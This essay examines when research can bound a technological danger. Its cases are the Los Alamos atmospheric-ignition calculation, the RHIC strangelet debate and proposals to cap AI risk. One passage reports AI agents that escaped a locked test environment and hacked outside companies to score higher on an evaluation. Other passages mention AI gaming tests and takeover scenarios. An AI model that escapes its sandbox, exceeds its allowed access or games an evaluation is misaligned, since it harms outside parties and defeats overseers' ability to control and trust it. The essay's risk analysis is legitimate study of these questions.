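# Bounded and open-ended uncertainty in technology risk: when research can bound a danger, and what to do when it cannot

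## Two kinds of uncertainty and the decision they bear on

A new technology often brings a danger whose likelihood nobody knows when the work begins. Sometimes researchers can put an upper limit on that danger in advance. They calculate that the harmful process cannot sustain itself, find that the same process has occurred many times in nature without harm, or test until failures look rare enough. In other cases, more research barely reduces the uncertainty, and wider use of the technology can increase it. Regulators, funders and laboratories need to work out which case they face, because it affects whether risky research should stop, slow down or continue within limits.

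### An argument about the first atomic test

The question came up in the summer of 2026 in a dispute about history. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI research. Signatories could add comments in a personal capacity, and the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) recorded seventy of these comments that day in a plain-text copy of the site.

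One came from Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, who thought American laboratories could coordinate with one another and worried more about an arms race with China. Zhao cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent, saying its scientists thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and "chose to run a test detonation anyways". Zhao feared that states racing each other would take similarly excessive risks with AI and deploy it without proper safeguards, and that humanity could lose key infrastructure or control over its own affairs as a result.

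Someone soon replied on an online forum, agreeing that the project's scientists had raised the alarm but rejecting the rest of the story. According to the reply, the scientists had feared that nitrogen nuclei might fuse, not that oxygen might burn, and they had calculated that such a reaction could not sustain itself, so the test was not a gamble with the atmosphere.

The reply shows that Zhao's precedent does not hold, but it does little to weaken Zhao's argument about the risks that frightened rivals will accept. It also reveals a difference between the bomb and the harms on Zhao's list. Whether a bomb could ignite the air depended only on how nuclei behave, so the answer was the same whoever built the bomb and however much they feared Germany. No single fact of that kind determines whether the harms on Zhao's list will occur. Whether AI systems bring down a power grid, for example, depends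 on which systems companies release, what safeguards they fit, who gets access, and what the grid's operators do in the meantime, all of which rivalry can change.

Another signatory, Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, described the difficulty more precisely than either side of the dispute did. In the comment that akrolsmir copied, Dotiwalla wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it "will keep behaving well when it matters".

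### Risk, uncertainty and bounds

A bound is a justified upper limit on the probability or size of a stated harm. It can be useful without being an estimate. For example, a physicist can show that a probability is below one in a billion without showing how far below. A bound applies only to the stated harm, so a limit on the chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere did not cover its radioactive fallout. Verification-driven research is work to find out whether a feared harm can happen, and how likely it is, before or alongside the risky work.

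Classifications of what people do not know usually start with the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserved "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience. He used "uncertainty" for cases where we do not know the distribution, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

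An unprecedented event, such as the first atomic test, is not necessarily uncertain in Knight's sense. Knight wrote that an event's uniqueness does not matter if one can calculate a real probability for it. He thought this was rarely possible in business. It is possible more often in physics, because a theory tested on small things can apply to a large event that has never occurred.

Knight also saw that grouping many ventures together turns their losses into a predictable cost. An insurer can absorb a fire in one house because most houses do not burn. He allowed that a sensible person might treat one kind of decision as wholly isolated, namely one that stakes an entire fortune or a life. A large enough irreversible harm, meaning one that stopping afterwards does not undo, is of this kind because there may be no later cases over which to average the loss.

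Knight's terms do not distinguish chance from ignorance. Suppose an urn holds thirty red balls and sixty others, which are either all yellow or all black. An observer repeatedly draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back. The chance of red is one in three on every draw, and studying the urn's contents will not reveal which ball comes next. This is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. The observer also does not know the colour of the sixty balls. This is epistemic uncertainty, because the colour is already fixed and the observer only lacks knowledge of it. The first ball that is not red removes this uncertainty. The probability of still not knowing the colour after *n* draws is (1/3)ⁿ, which is about 0.4 per cent after five.

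The colour of the sixty balls is an example of bounded uncertainty. Uncertainty is bounded when it concerns a fixed quantity and one can expect calculation, observation or testing to narrow it, even if it is very wide at first. It is open-ended when nobody can rely on further research to limit it, because the quantity changes, new kinds of harm appear, or use of the technology grows faster than testing.

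The bound in the urn example can also be wrong, because the arithmetic relies on someone's word that the sixty balls share one colour. If there were fifty-nine yellow balls and one black one, an observer who drew a yellow ball would wrongly conclude that all sixty were yellow. Model error is the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate is wrong. Drawing more balls reduces it a little here, since the black one may turn up, but repeating a calculation that starts from a false premise does not.

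Deep uncertainty is related to these but distinct from them. It covers situations in which the right models or the probability distributions are unknown, unclear or undefined. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in *Introduction*, call it "severe uncertainty" and extend it to doubt about the correct theory of rational choice and about the ethics of the case. They quote John Maynard Keynes, who regarded the prospect of a European war as uncertain, as well as the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, but not roulette. He thought there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability on such uncertain matters.

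Deep uncertainty describes what people know at a given moment, while whether uncertainty is open-ended depends on whether further work could bound the danger. A danger can be deeply uncertain one month and firmly bounded the next if someone finds the right model. So not knowing the odds is, by itself, a weak reason to stop research, though it may be a good reason to spend some weeks estimating them first.

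### What it means for uncertainty to grow with scale

People who want to slow a technology down often argue that the uncertainty grows with its scale. Scale can mean how large the technology is, how capable it is, or how widely it is used, and one can increase without the others. A chatbot can gain ten times as many users without becoming more capable. The claim that uncertainty grows can also mean at least three things, which call for different responses.

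Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could occur, such as particle collisions, miles driven or uses of an AI model. More exposure makes harm more likely, even when uncertainty about the probability of harm on each occasion stays the same. If that probability is *p* and the *N* occasions are independent, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* at one in a million, this probability is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand occasions and about 63 per cent for a million.

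Uncertainty about *p*, the chance of harm on one occasion, matters more as the number of occasions, *N*, grows. Suppose researchers know only that *p* lies between one in a billion and one in a million. Over a thousand occasions, the chance of at least one harm is at most 0.1 per cent, which for many harms would be low enough to accept. Over a million occasions, the same range of *p* gives a chance between 0.1 per cent and 63 per cent. If *p* is at most *u*, the chance of at least one harm is at most *N* × *u*, whether or not the occasions are independent, but this bound is useless once *N* × *u* reaches one. Dependence still matters in another way, because every copy of an AI model shares the same flaws and many failures may happen together.

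**A quantity that changes.** If someone swaps balls in the urn between draws, past draws lose their value as evidence, and the observer can end up knowing less about the present contents than an hour before. For harms that may occur at any time, the changing quantity is often the hazard rate, the chance of the harm per unit of time given that it has not yet happened.

A changing risk can still be bounded if people know how it changes. Knight pointed out that if all changes followed known laws, people could foresee them, and that the trouble comes from imperfect knowledge of the future. An engineer who knows how fast a bearing wears can put an upper limit on the chance that it fails next year, even though the hazard rate is rising. Setting a limit is harder when a quantity changes by a rule nobody knows, or faster than anyone can measure it. Learning takes time, as Knight remarked, and the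 situation changes while people learn.

Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI, described AI in these terms in one of the comments that akrolsmir copied. Carroll expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the consequences of misuse and misalignment. If that is right, a careful test of one model does little to bound the danger from a model released a month later. Carroll's colleague Leo Gao compared the point at which AI systems can build better AI systems to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Both processes could feed their own growth, but only the nuclear one can be reliably calculated. A chain reaction grows when each fission causes on average more than one further fission, and physicists can calculate that number for a given lump of metal. There is no agreed way to measure its counterpart for AI research, and it might change as the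 systems improve. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* called the size of the acceleration hard to predict.

A technology may cause a harm that nobody had listed, as if someone reached into an urn of balls and drew out something else. Knight also allowed for occurrences so unexpected that one can hardly call them errors of judgement. Andreoletti and colleagues argue that technology developers often ignore this sort of uncertainty because exact methods handle it badly. A bound starts from a stated harm, so even a carefully derived one gives no protection against harms that nobody has stated.

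Pure examples are hard to find because someone has usually already described a version of the harm. An incident in July 2026 comes fairly close. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Safety researchers had warned for years about AI systems that game their tests, so this harm could have been imagined. But it arose from an evaluation, which is meant to help limit a danger, and a list of what customers might do with the finished product would have left it out.

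When risk grows because there are more occasions for harm, developers can make each occasion safer or allow fewer of them. When the quantity being measured keeps changing, they need to measure it repeatedly and keep the change slow enough for the measurements to keep up. These remedies do little about harms that nobody has listed. For those, it is more promising to limit the size of the damage than its probability. Keeping an experiment small and sealed off, for instance, limits many kinds of harm without anyone having to name them.

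### Why the line does not run between physics and society

A physical danger can be open-ended and a social one bounded. The estimated range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause barely changed over more than thirty years of research. Some social behaviour, meanwhile, is quite predictable. Knight observed that shoppers do not know what they will want, how much of it or how badly, but a producer who sells to many of them can predict their wants fairly well. Individual whims cancel out in a large enough group, though less well when people copy one another, as in a bank run.

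The risks of AI models are hard to classify as either bounded or open-ended. A trained model is fixed in one respect, since its internal numbers stay the same until someone retrains it, and researchers can run it as often as they like. But the requests it receives, the tools connected to it and the people relying on it change. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that benefiting from AI depends on understanding how many people use advanced systems in concert, and that this understanding takes time to acquire. If people can acquire it, as Hughes evidently thinks, the same danger could be open-ended at one speed of deployment and bounded at a slower one.

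Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a pause is about that possibility. Supporters are counting on learning by waiting, which means finding out about a danger while the technology stays at its present scale. Opponents may reply that the relevant facts can be learned only by doing, which means scaling the technology up. Who is right depends on the danger. Opponents have a point about some dangers, because nobody can observe how a million people use a system that only a hundred people have.

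### The order of the judgement

The judgement starts with stating what would happen, to whom, over what period, and how small the probability would have to be for the work to proceed. Physicists could work on a danger stated as "self-sustaining fusion in the air after one detonation". Zhao's "general disempowerment of humanity" has to be broken down into particular routes before anyone can place a limit on it, and the list of routes may be incomplete.

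The next step is to try to bound the danger by calculation, by evidence from comparable natural events, or by testing. These methods fail in different ways, so agreement between two of them is stronger evidence than a second run of either, and any resulting limit needs an allowance for model error. Researchers then have to check whether the limit still holds at the planned scale, because one that holds for one experiment, one model or a thousand users may not hold for what the developers intend to do next year.

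The choice between stopping, slowing and continuing can usefully be considered only after that. A pause halts a defined line of work for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Research under controls continues with limits on scale, requirements for containment and monitoring, and conditions for stopping. Those who defend continuing it may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. People who start with the choice tend to pick the description of the danger that suits it, and both sides did this to some extent in the dispute over the atomic test.

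A failed search for a bound shows only that nobody has been able to rule out a large danger. How much that should count depends on how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether more time would help.

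## Saying what must be bounded and how small the bound must be

Anyone bounding a danger has to specify the harm, the unit of exposure, the period, the people who would bear the harm, and the probability that would be low enough to go ahead. If one is missing, a correct calculation can support a false conclusion. Several such mistakes occurred in the debate over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that smashes gold nuclei together.

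Some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists (Busza and colleagues, and Dar and colleagues) used astronomical evidence to put upper limits on the probability. Both groups also had theoretical reasons for thinking the disaster impossible. The physicist Adrian Kent (2002) set the theory aside in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, first circulated in 2000, and asked whether the limits alone were low enough to reassure anyone.

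### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Dar and colleagues' main limit on the chance that RHIC would rapidly destroy the Earth during its ten scheduled years was 2 in 100 million. They concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years, but Kent pointed out that this does not follow. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs, and if the risk in each were as high as the limit allowed, the collider would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth by the end.

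A bound must specify the harm as carefully as the period. Dar and colleagues gave a separate limit of 2 in a million for a slow catastrophe, in which the planet would last for some part of the next billion years. Anyone who quotes their limit on "destroying the Earth" without saying how fast the destruction would be could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

It also matters whether a risk could kill everyone at once. Kent conceded that most people accept a 2-in-100-million risk of death without worry, since an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year is about the same. But sharks kill people one at a time. If six billion people each ran a separate risk of 2 in 100 million, about 120 of them would die. If the collider exposed each of them to the same risk, either all of them would die or none would.

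In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues described limits on the risk as high as 1 in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error", without saying what they were comparing them with. After Kent criticised this, they removed the phrase, tightened the limits tenfold and declined to say what level would be acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then authorised the experiments based on the original version.

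### Multiplying by the number of people

Kent's own test starts by treating the limit as if it were the true probability, because someone who offers a limit as sufficient reassurance should be willing to proceed even if the risk is as high as the limit. He accepted that the true risk might be far lower, and that it was zero if current theory was right.

He then multiplied the limit by the world's population, about six billion at the time. The main limit of Dar and colleagues gives 120 expected deaths, an average over many imagined repetitions. In a single run, the most likely result is that nobody dies. The revised limits of Busza and colleagues give a very wide range of expected deaths, depending on how cautious their assumptions were.

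| Limit for ten years of RHIC | Probability | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, fast destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, intermediate | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious | 2 in 100,000 | 120,000 |

Kent's abstract gives 60,000 deaths for the most cautious limit. That fits the figure of 1 in 100,000 near the start of his paper. He later gives the limit as 2 in 100,000, which doubles the deaths but does not undermine his argument.

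Finally, he asked whether officials would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, say through radiation. He thought they clearly would not have. A standard principle of risk analysis is that a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average loss, which is why people buy insurance even though the odds favour the insurer. On that principle, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

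Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent's multiplication is correct as an upper limit on expected deaths, though it would mislead anyone who took the 120 for a forecast. Others might object that Kent counted the experiment's possible harm and ignored its benefits. He replied that people who would refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for RHIC have already taken its benefits into account. A laboratory could still argue that the benefits justified the risk, but it would have to stop calling the risk negligible.

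The same arithmetic applies to the first atomic test, which one disputed account links to a probability of 3 in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that probability implies about 7,000 expected deaths. A government that expected the bomb to save more lives than that might have accepted the risk. The test would still have put everyone at risk, including people in neutral countries whom nobody had consulted.

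### How low is low enough

Kent looked for an acceptable level of risk in existing rules. The UK's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million a year for the people most exposed. Kent assumed that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five people, so the rule allows about five millionths of an expected death a year. A disaster that killed six billion people would have the same expected death toll if its probability were slightly under 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

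That counts only people now alive. The board also wanted future people to have at least as much protection as present ones, and Kent made a rough attempt to include them. If the population stays at ten billion and each person lives for a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁷ lives over the billion years the Earth has left. In his round figures, this is ten million times the present population, so the acceptable probability falls to about 10⁻²² a year.

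Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". It would allow an artificial extinction risk if it were smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, which Kent put at about 10⁻⁹ a year. The main limit of Dar and colleagues is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, so it narrowly fails even this test. Kent disliked the reasoning. He wrote that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

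The strictest of these standards is ten trillion times tighter than the loosest, and research on strangelets could not show which is right. Choosing between them is a decision about values, and Kent wanted the public to make it before anyone proposed a particular experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in the result. In practice, rules have often come after the damage, which would be too late for a harm that left no survivors. The United States, for example, introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed, as the European think tank CFG recalls in *Establishing ai risk thresholds*.

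### Big bang, low bar

*Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), proposed a slogan for the principle behind Kent's argument, which is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He wanted the slogan to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

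The principle affects who bears the burden of proof. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. Price concluded that those who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe need a stronger case than those who want to investigate it.

Price's attempt to quantify acceptable risk shows how easy it is to leave out the unit of exposure. He began with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100 launches. For a safer comparison, he chose commercial aviation, where he estimated about one serious accident in ten million flights. He offered this as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

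But a flight has no obvious counterpart in AI. The limit allows 800 expected deaths among eight billion people if it applies once, to the whole technology, and about 800,000 if it applies separately to each of a thousand models. An airliner carries at most a few hundred people, so by Price's own principle, a technology that puts everyone at risk should have a much lower probability limit than an airline.

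Critics reply that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a victim into handing over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Kent's figures are open to this objection. Counting future people made his limit ten million times stricter, though no one had learned anything new about colliders, and he had not even included people who might one day live on other planets.

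Price thought the objection reasonable but irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities that people claim are far from tiny. His reply doesn't answer the objection for colliders. Kent faced a similar charge, that his criteria were impossibly Utopian, and replied that nobody had seriously tried to meet them. He argued that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the limits on RHIC's risk a good deal, and that a policy that proved impossible to apply consistently would have to change. His argument is persuasive for lowering the bound by the first few factors of ten, but much less so for reaching 10⁻²² a year, where the chance of a mistake in the calculation would far exceed the bound itself.

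The objection is weaker when a small probability leads to an investigation rather than a ban. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, which easily justifies a few weeks of a physicist's time. A ban needs a stronger argument because the abandoned research might have prevented some other disaster, and the calculation must include that remote possibility too.

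### How a monthly cap adds up

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested in August 2026 that the US government could cap the existential risk that each leading AI company creates. Outside assessors with access to the companies would estimate that risk. The paper's example was a limit of 1 per cent per company per month.

A company exactly at the cap has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in a month. Its chance of avoiding one for a year is 0.99¹², or about 89 per cent, so the cap allows an annual risk of about 11 per cent. For five such companies with independent risks, the chance that all avoid catastrophe for a year is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent, so the total annual risk is about 45 per cent. If the companies always failed together, the total would be about 11 per cent. It could not be much more than 45 per cent, because five risks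 of 1 per cent add up to at most 5 per cent in any month, or about 46 per cent over a year.

The length of the period matters just as much. The AI Futures Project supposed that, at full speed, it would take eighteen months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It thought regulation might reduce that chance to around 40 per cent. Three companies at the cap for eighteen months would produce a risk of about 42 per cent. If the regulation stretched the work over thirty months, the same cap would allow about 60 per cent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of such rules, makes the related point that a monthly ceiling limits total risk only loosely, whereas a budget for cumulative risk would limit it directly.

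The AI Futures Project admitted that its example of one per cent a month was enormously high. It noted that the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. One per cent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is some 14,000 times higher, and the harm would be far worse. The group chose its number by asking how low the United States could bring the risk while staying ahead of China.

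Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project reasons similarly about the group's preferred plan, an international agreement. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under that plan, but considers every alternative worse. When the acceptable level of risk is set by comparing alternatives in this way, it depends on forecasts of what rivals would do as well as on any assessment of the AI systems.

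### Harms that have no moment of happening

Anyone who uses expected deaths or a monthly cap assumes an event that either happens or does not. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that much writing on AI is based on the same assumption, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's description of catastrophe as "a single decisive event". She contrasts this with an accumulative route, in which smaller harms weaken a society until a modest shock brings it down. In her imagined world of 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, attackers use hacked household devices against power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

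It is hard to say which probability a regulator should cap in such a world. The final shock might be an ordinary one that a healthy society would absorb, so its probability is a poor measure of the danger. Each earlier harm might be too small to count as an existential risk, much as no single tonne of carbon dioxide changes the climate. Even the hazard rate is hard to apply, because it assumes that the harm has not yet happened, and people living through a long decline might disagree about whether it had.

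The AI Futures Project faces this difficulty even with an AI takeover, which it expects to involve many steps. It considers late markers, such as the death of more than a billion people, and early ones, such as a company's chief executive losing the ability to switch off its data centre. Governments may have lost the power to respond by the time a late marker appears. Early markers leave time to act but are vaguer and harder to agree on.

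A regulator can still ask for the probability that society will cross a chosen marker by a chosen date. That gives researchers something definite to estimate, but it does not show how much each company or product should be allowed to contribute. Climate policy can divide up a limit on warming because scientists can estimate, within a range, how much warming a given amount of emissions causes. Kasirzadeh suggests that thresholds for AI's social harms should draw on past trends, expert judgement and continual monitoring, but she does not set their values. There is no accepted way to add the damage from disinformation to the damage from lost jobs, so a regulator could keep each within its own limit and still not know whether the combination was safe.

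## Bounding a danger by calculation: the first atomic bomb

Igniting the atmosphere would have been a single event with a known cause, so physicists could calculate what it would take. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller did this in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a secret Los Alamos report (LA-602). They asked whether an explosion could heat the air enough for its nuclei to fuse, and whether the energy from that fusion could then ignite the surrounding air.

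Fusion adds energy to the hot air, while radiation carries energy away. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it, the reaction dies out.

### The reaction they feared

Air is mostly nitrogen. Nuclei repel one another electrically, but two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and then break up into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a fast helium nucleus). This releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles. Oxygen, which Zhao thought might ignite, has a more stable nucleus and would yield comparatively little energy.

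When the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* by Wiescher and Langanke (2024). Physicists express this as a cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another, and measure it in barns. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still had no measurements a year later, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed a cross section of two barns, roughly the geometrical size of the colliding nuclei, which means that every direct hit causes fusion. In one version of the calculation, they applied this figure even to slow collisions, ignoring the repulsion between nuclei that stops most such collisions from causing fusion. In another, they allowed for the repulsion. They also assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, although some possible reactions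 release less.

They also checked for other fuels. A bomb over the sea would throw up clouds of steam, and the hydrogen in steam can react with nitrogen. They concluded that this could add little to the energy they had already allowed for by exaggerating the nitrogen reaction. Fusion would also release neutrons and alpha particles, which might set off further reactions. But experimenters had measured how readily these particles react with nitrogen, and the highest values were only about an eighth of a barn.

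### Energy gained and energy lost

At a given temperature, the energy that fusion adds each second for each nitrogen nucleus is

gain = ½ × *N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the cross section, and *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The angle brackets mean an average over all collisions at that temperature, and the factor of one half avoids counting each pair twice. Physicists often state very high temperatures in MeV, with 1 MeV equal to about 11.6 billion degrees. At a temperature of 10 MeV, a cross section of two barns gives a gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

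The air loses energy through its electrons. At these temperatures, electrons break free of their atoms, and the fast nuclei pass some of their energy to the free electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung, or braking radiation. The hot air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. To find the rate of loss, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it from the nuclei.

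They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It is in the thousands at lower temperatures, where few collisions are hard enough to cause fusion, and it falls as the air gets hotter. It reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, where the air would still lose about 60 per cent more energy than it gained.

The margin of 1.6, which may seem small for a danger this large, already includes the exaggerations. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so if the true cross section were one barn, the ratio would be about 3.2, while a cross section above about 3.2 barns would have removed the margin at that temperature.

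The report also covers the case of a fireball large enough to trap its own radiation. Wiescher and Langanke note that the fireball of the first test was opaque and held its heat, though it was far cooler than 10 MeV. Filling a region with radiation at 10 MeV would take many orders of magnitude more energy than fusion in the air could supply. A large hot region also loses extra energy because X-rays collide with electrons on their way out and take energy from them, a process known as inverse Compton scattering. The larger the region, the more of these collisions occur.

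### How much air a bomb would have to heat

Heating a small pocket of air would not be enough, because the alpha particles would carry their energy out of it. The report estimates that an alpha particle travels about 57 metres through the hot air, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere of roughly that radius. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the sphere's 3 × 10³¹ or so nitrogen nuclei would have an average energy of 15 MeV each, for a total of about 18,000 megatons of TNT. That is nearly 900,000 times the energy of the 20-kiloton bomb in the first test, without counting the energy the electrons would absorb. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, so the bomb fell short by a factor closer to 90 million.

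This part of the argument weakens as bombs grow. Two nitrogen nuclei can also turn into carbon and oxygen, which are heavier than alpha particles and stop sooner, so a sphere about 7 metres in radius would be large enough. By the same calculation, heating the nuclei in that sphere to 10 MeV takes about 33 megatons, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. Only part of a bomb's energy heats the air, but the report warned that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb in this respect.

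The comparison of loss with gain doesn't have this weakness, because it holds at any temperature the air reaches. Wiescher and Langanke read the report as leaving open a potential danger from much larger bombs. But the report's summary adds that inverse Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with bombs large enough to heat the required volume.

On the last page, the three authors were less certain, allowing for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world with radioactivity, a harm their calculation did not bound. They ended by urging more research because of the complexity of their argument and its "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

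Oak Ridge National Laboratory did further work in the early 1950s, building an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, the experimenters were not told directly why the data were needed. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability of fusion was lower than expected from the geometrical size of the nuclei. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated what a self-spreading nuclear explosion in the sea would require. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and the bomb would have to release 20 million megatons.

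### What the scientists knew before the test

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished their report thirteen months after the first test, so it is not conclusive evidence of what anyone believed beforehand. The worry dates from a meeting at Berkeley in July 1942. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a history of early fusion research, the meeting included Teller, Konopinski and Hans Bethe, who later ran the theory division at Los Alamos.

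Bethe recounted the episode in a 1991 interview, which the journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller asked whether a bomb might make the nitrogen in the air react. This alarmed Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, who went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe looked into the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He recalled that this quickly convinced Teller, and also Oppenheimer when he returned.

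Wiescher and Langanke place Oppenheimer's journey in the summer of 1942. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it in July 1943, which is hard to reconcile with Bethe's account. Compton recalled in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that further experiments were needed. If so, they did not get the most relevant one, a measurement of nitrogen fusion, before the test.

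Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on the question in 1943. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that the calculations had shown losses would exceed gains "no matter how high the temperature". This closely matches the argument of the 1946 report, but Hawkins was also writing after the test. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was trying to reassure people about the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to play up the earlier doubt.

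On balance, the evidence suggests that the physicists who worked on the problem considered it settled before July 1945, on theoretical grounds, without the key measurement. Fermi offered bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried during the test that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, might not work.

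The famous probability comes from a later and weaker source, an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Nautilus, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. That would make the figure a threshold for action, but later writers usually treat it as an estimate of the risk, and they disagree about its size. Horgan gives slightly less than one in three million, while a 2025 paper on AI gives three in 100,000, about ninety times as large.

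Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotations repeat his 1956 memoirs almost word for word. Bethe said that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations, let alone Konopinski's better ones. When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", he wrote in a letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

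Bethe was right that chance played no part in the physics, because air either can sustain the reaction or cannot. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore gave a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability. But someone deciding in 1945 whether to go ahead could still have asked how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake. We cannot rely on the "three in a million" figure for that probability, because no surviving calculation is known to have produced it.

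### Why the calculation worked

The method suited the problem because the danger stayed the same while physicists studied it, so one good calculation could cover every test. They also had laws they could trust well beyond the conditions in their laboratories. In 1938, George Gamow and Teller had calculated reaction rates the same way to study how stars burn, and the electrical repulsion between nuclei was among the best-understood effects in physics.

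The most important unknown, the cross section, had an upper limit. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could assume that every direct hit caused fusion and still find that losses exceeded gains, so they did not need to know the true value. Using a limit in this way is much easier than making an accurate prediction. Someone checking whether a bridge will hold a lorry can likewise assume that it is as heavy as the heaviest lorry on the road, without weighing it.

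The result also held for larger bombs, because the comparison of energy loss with energy gain did not depend on the bomb's size. The extra losses in a larger fireball increased the margin of safety. An assurance that covered only a 20-kiloton bomb would have needed replacing within a few years, when hydrogen bombs a thousand times more powerful arrived.

### Castle Bravo

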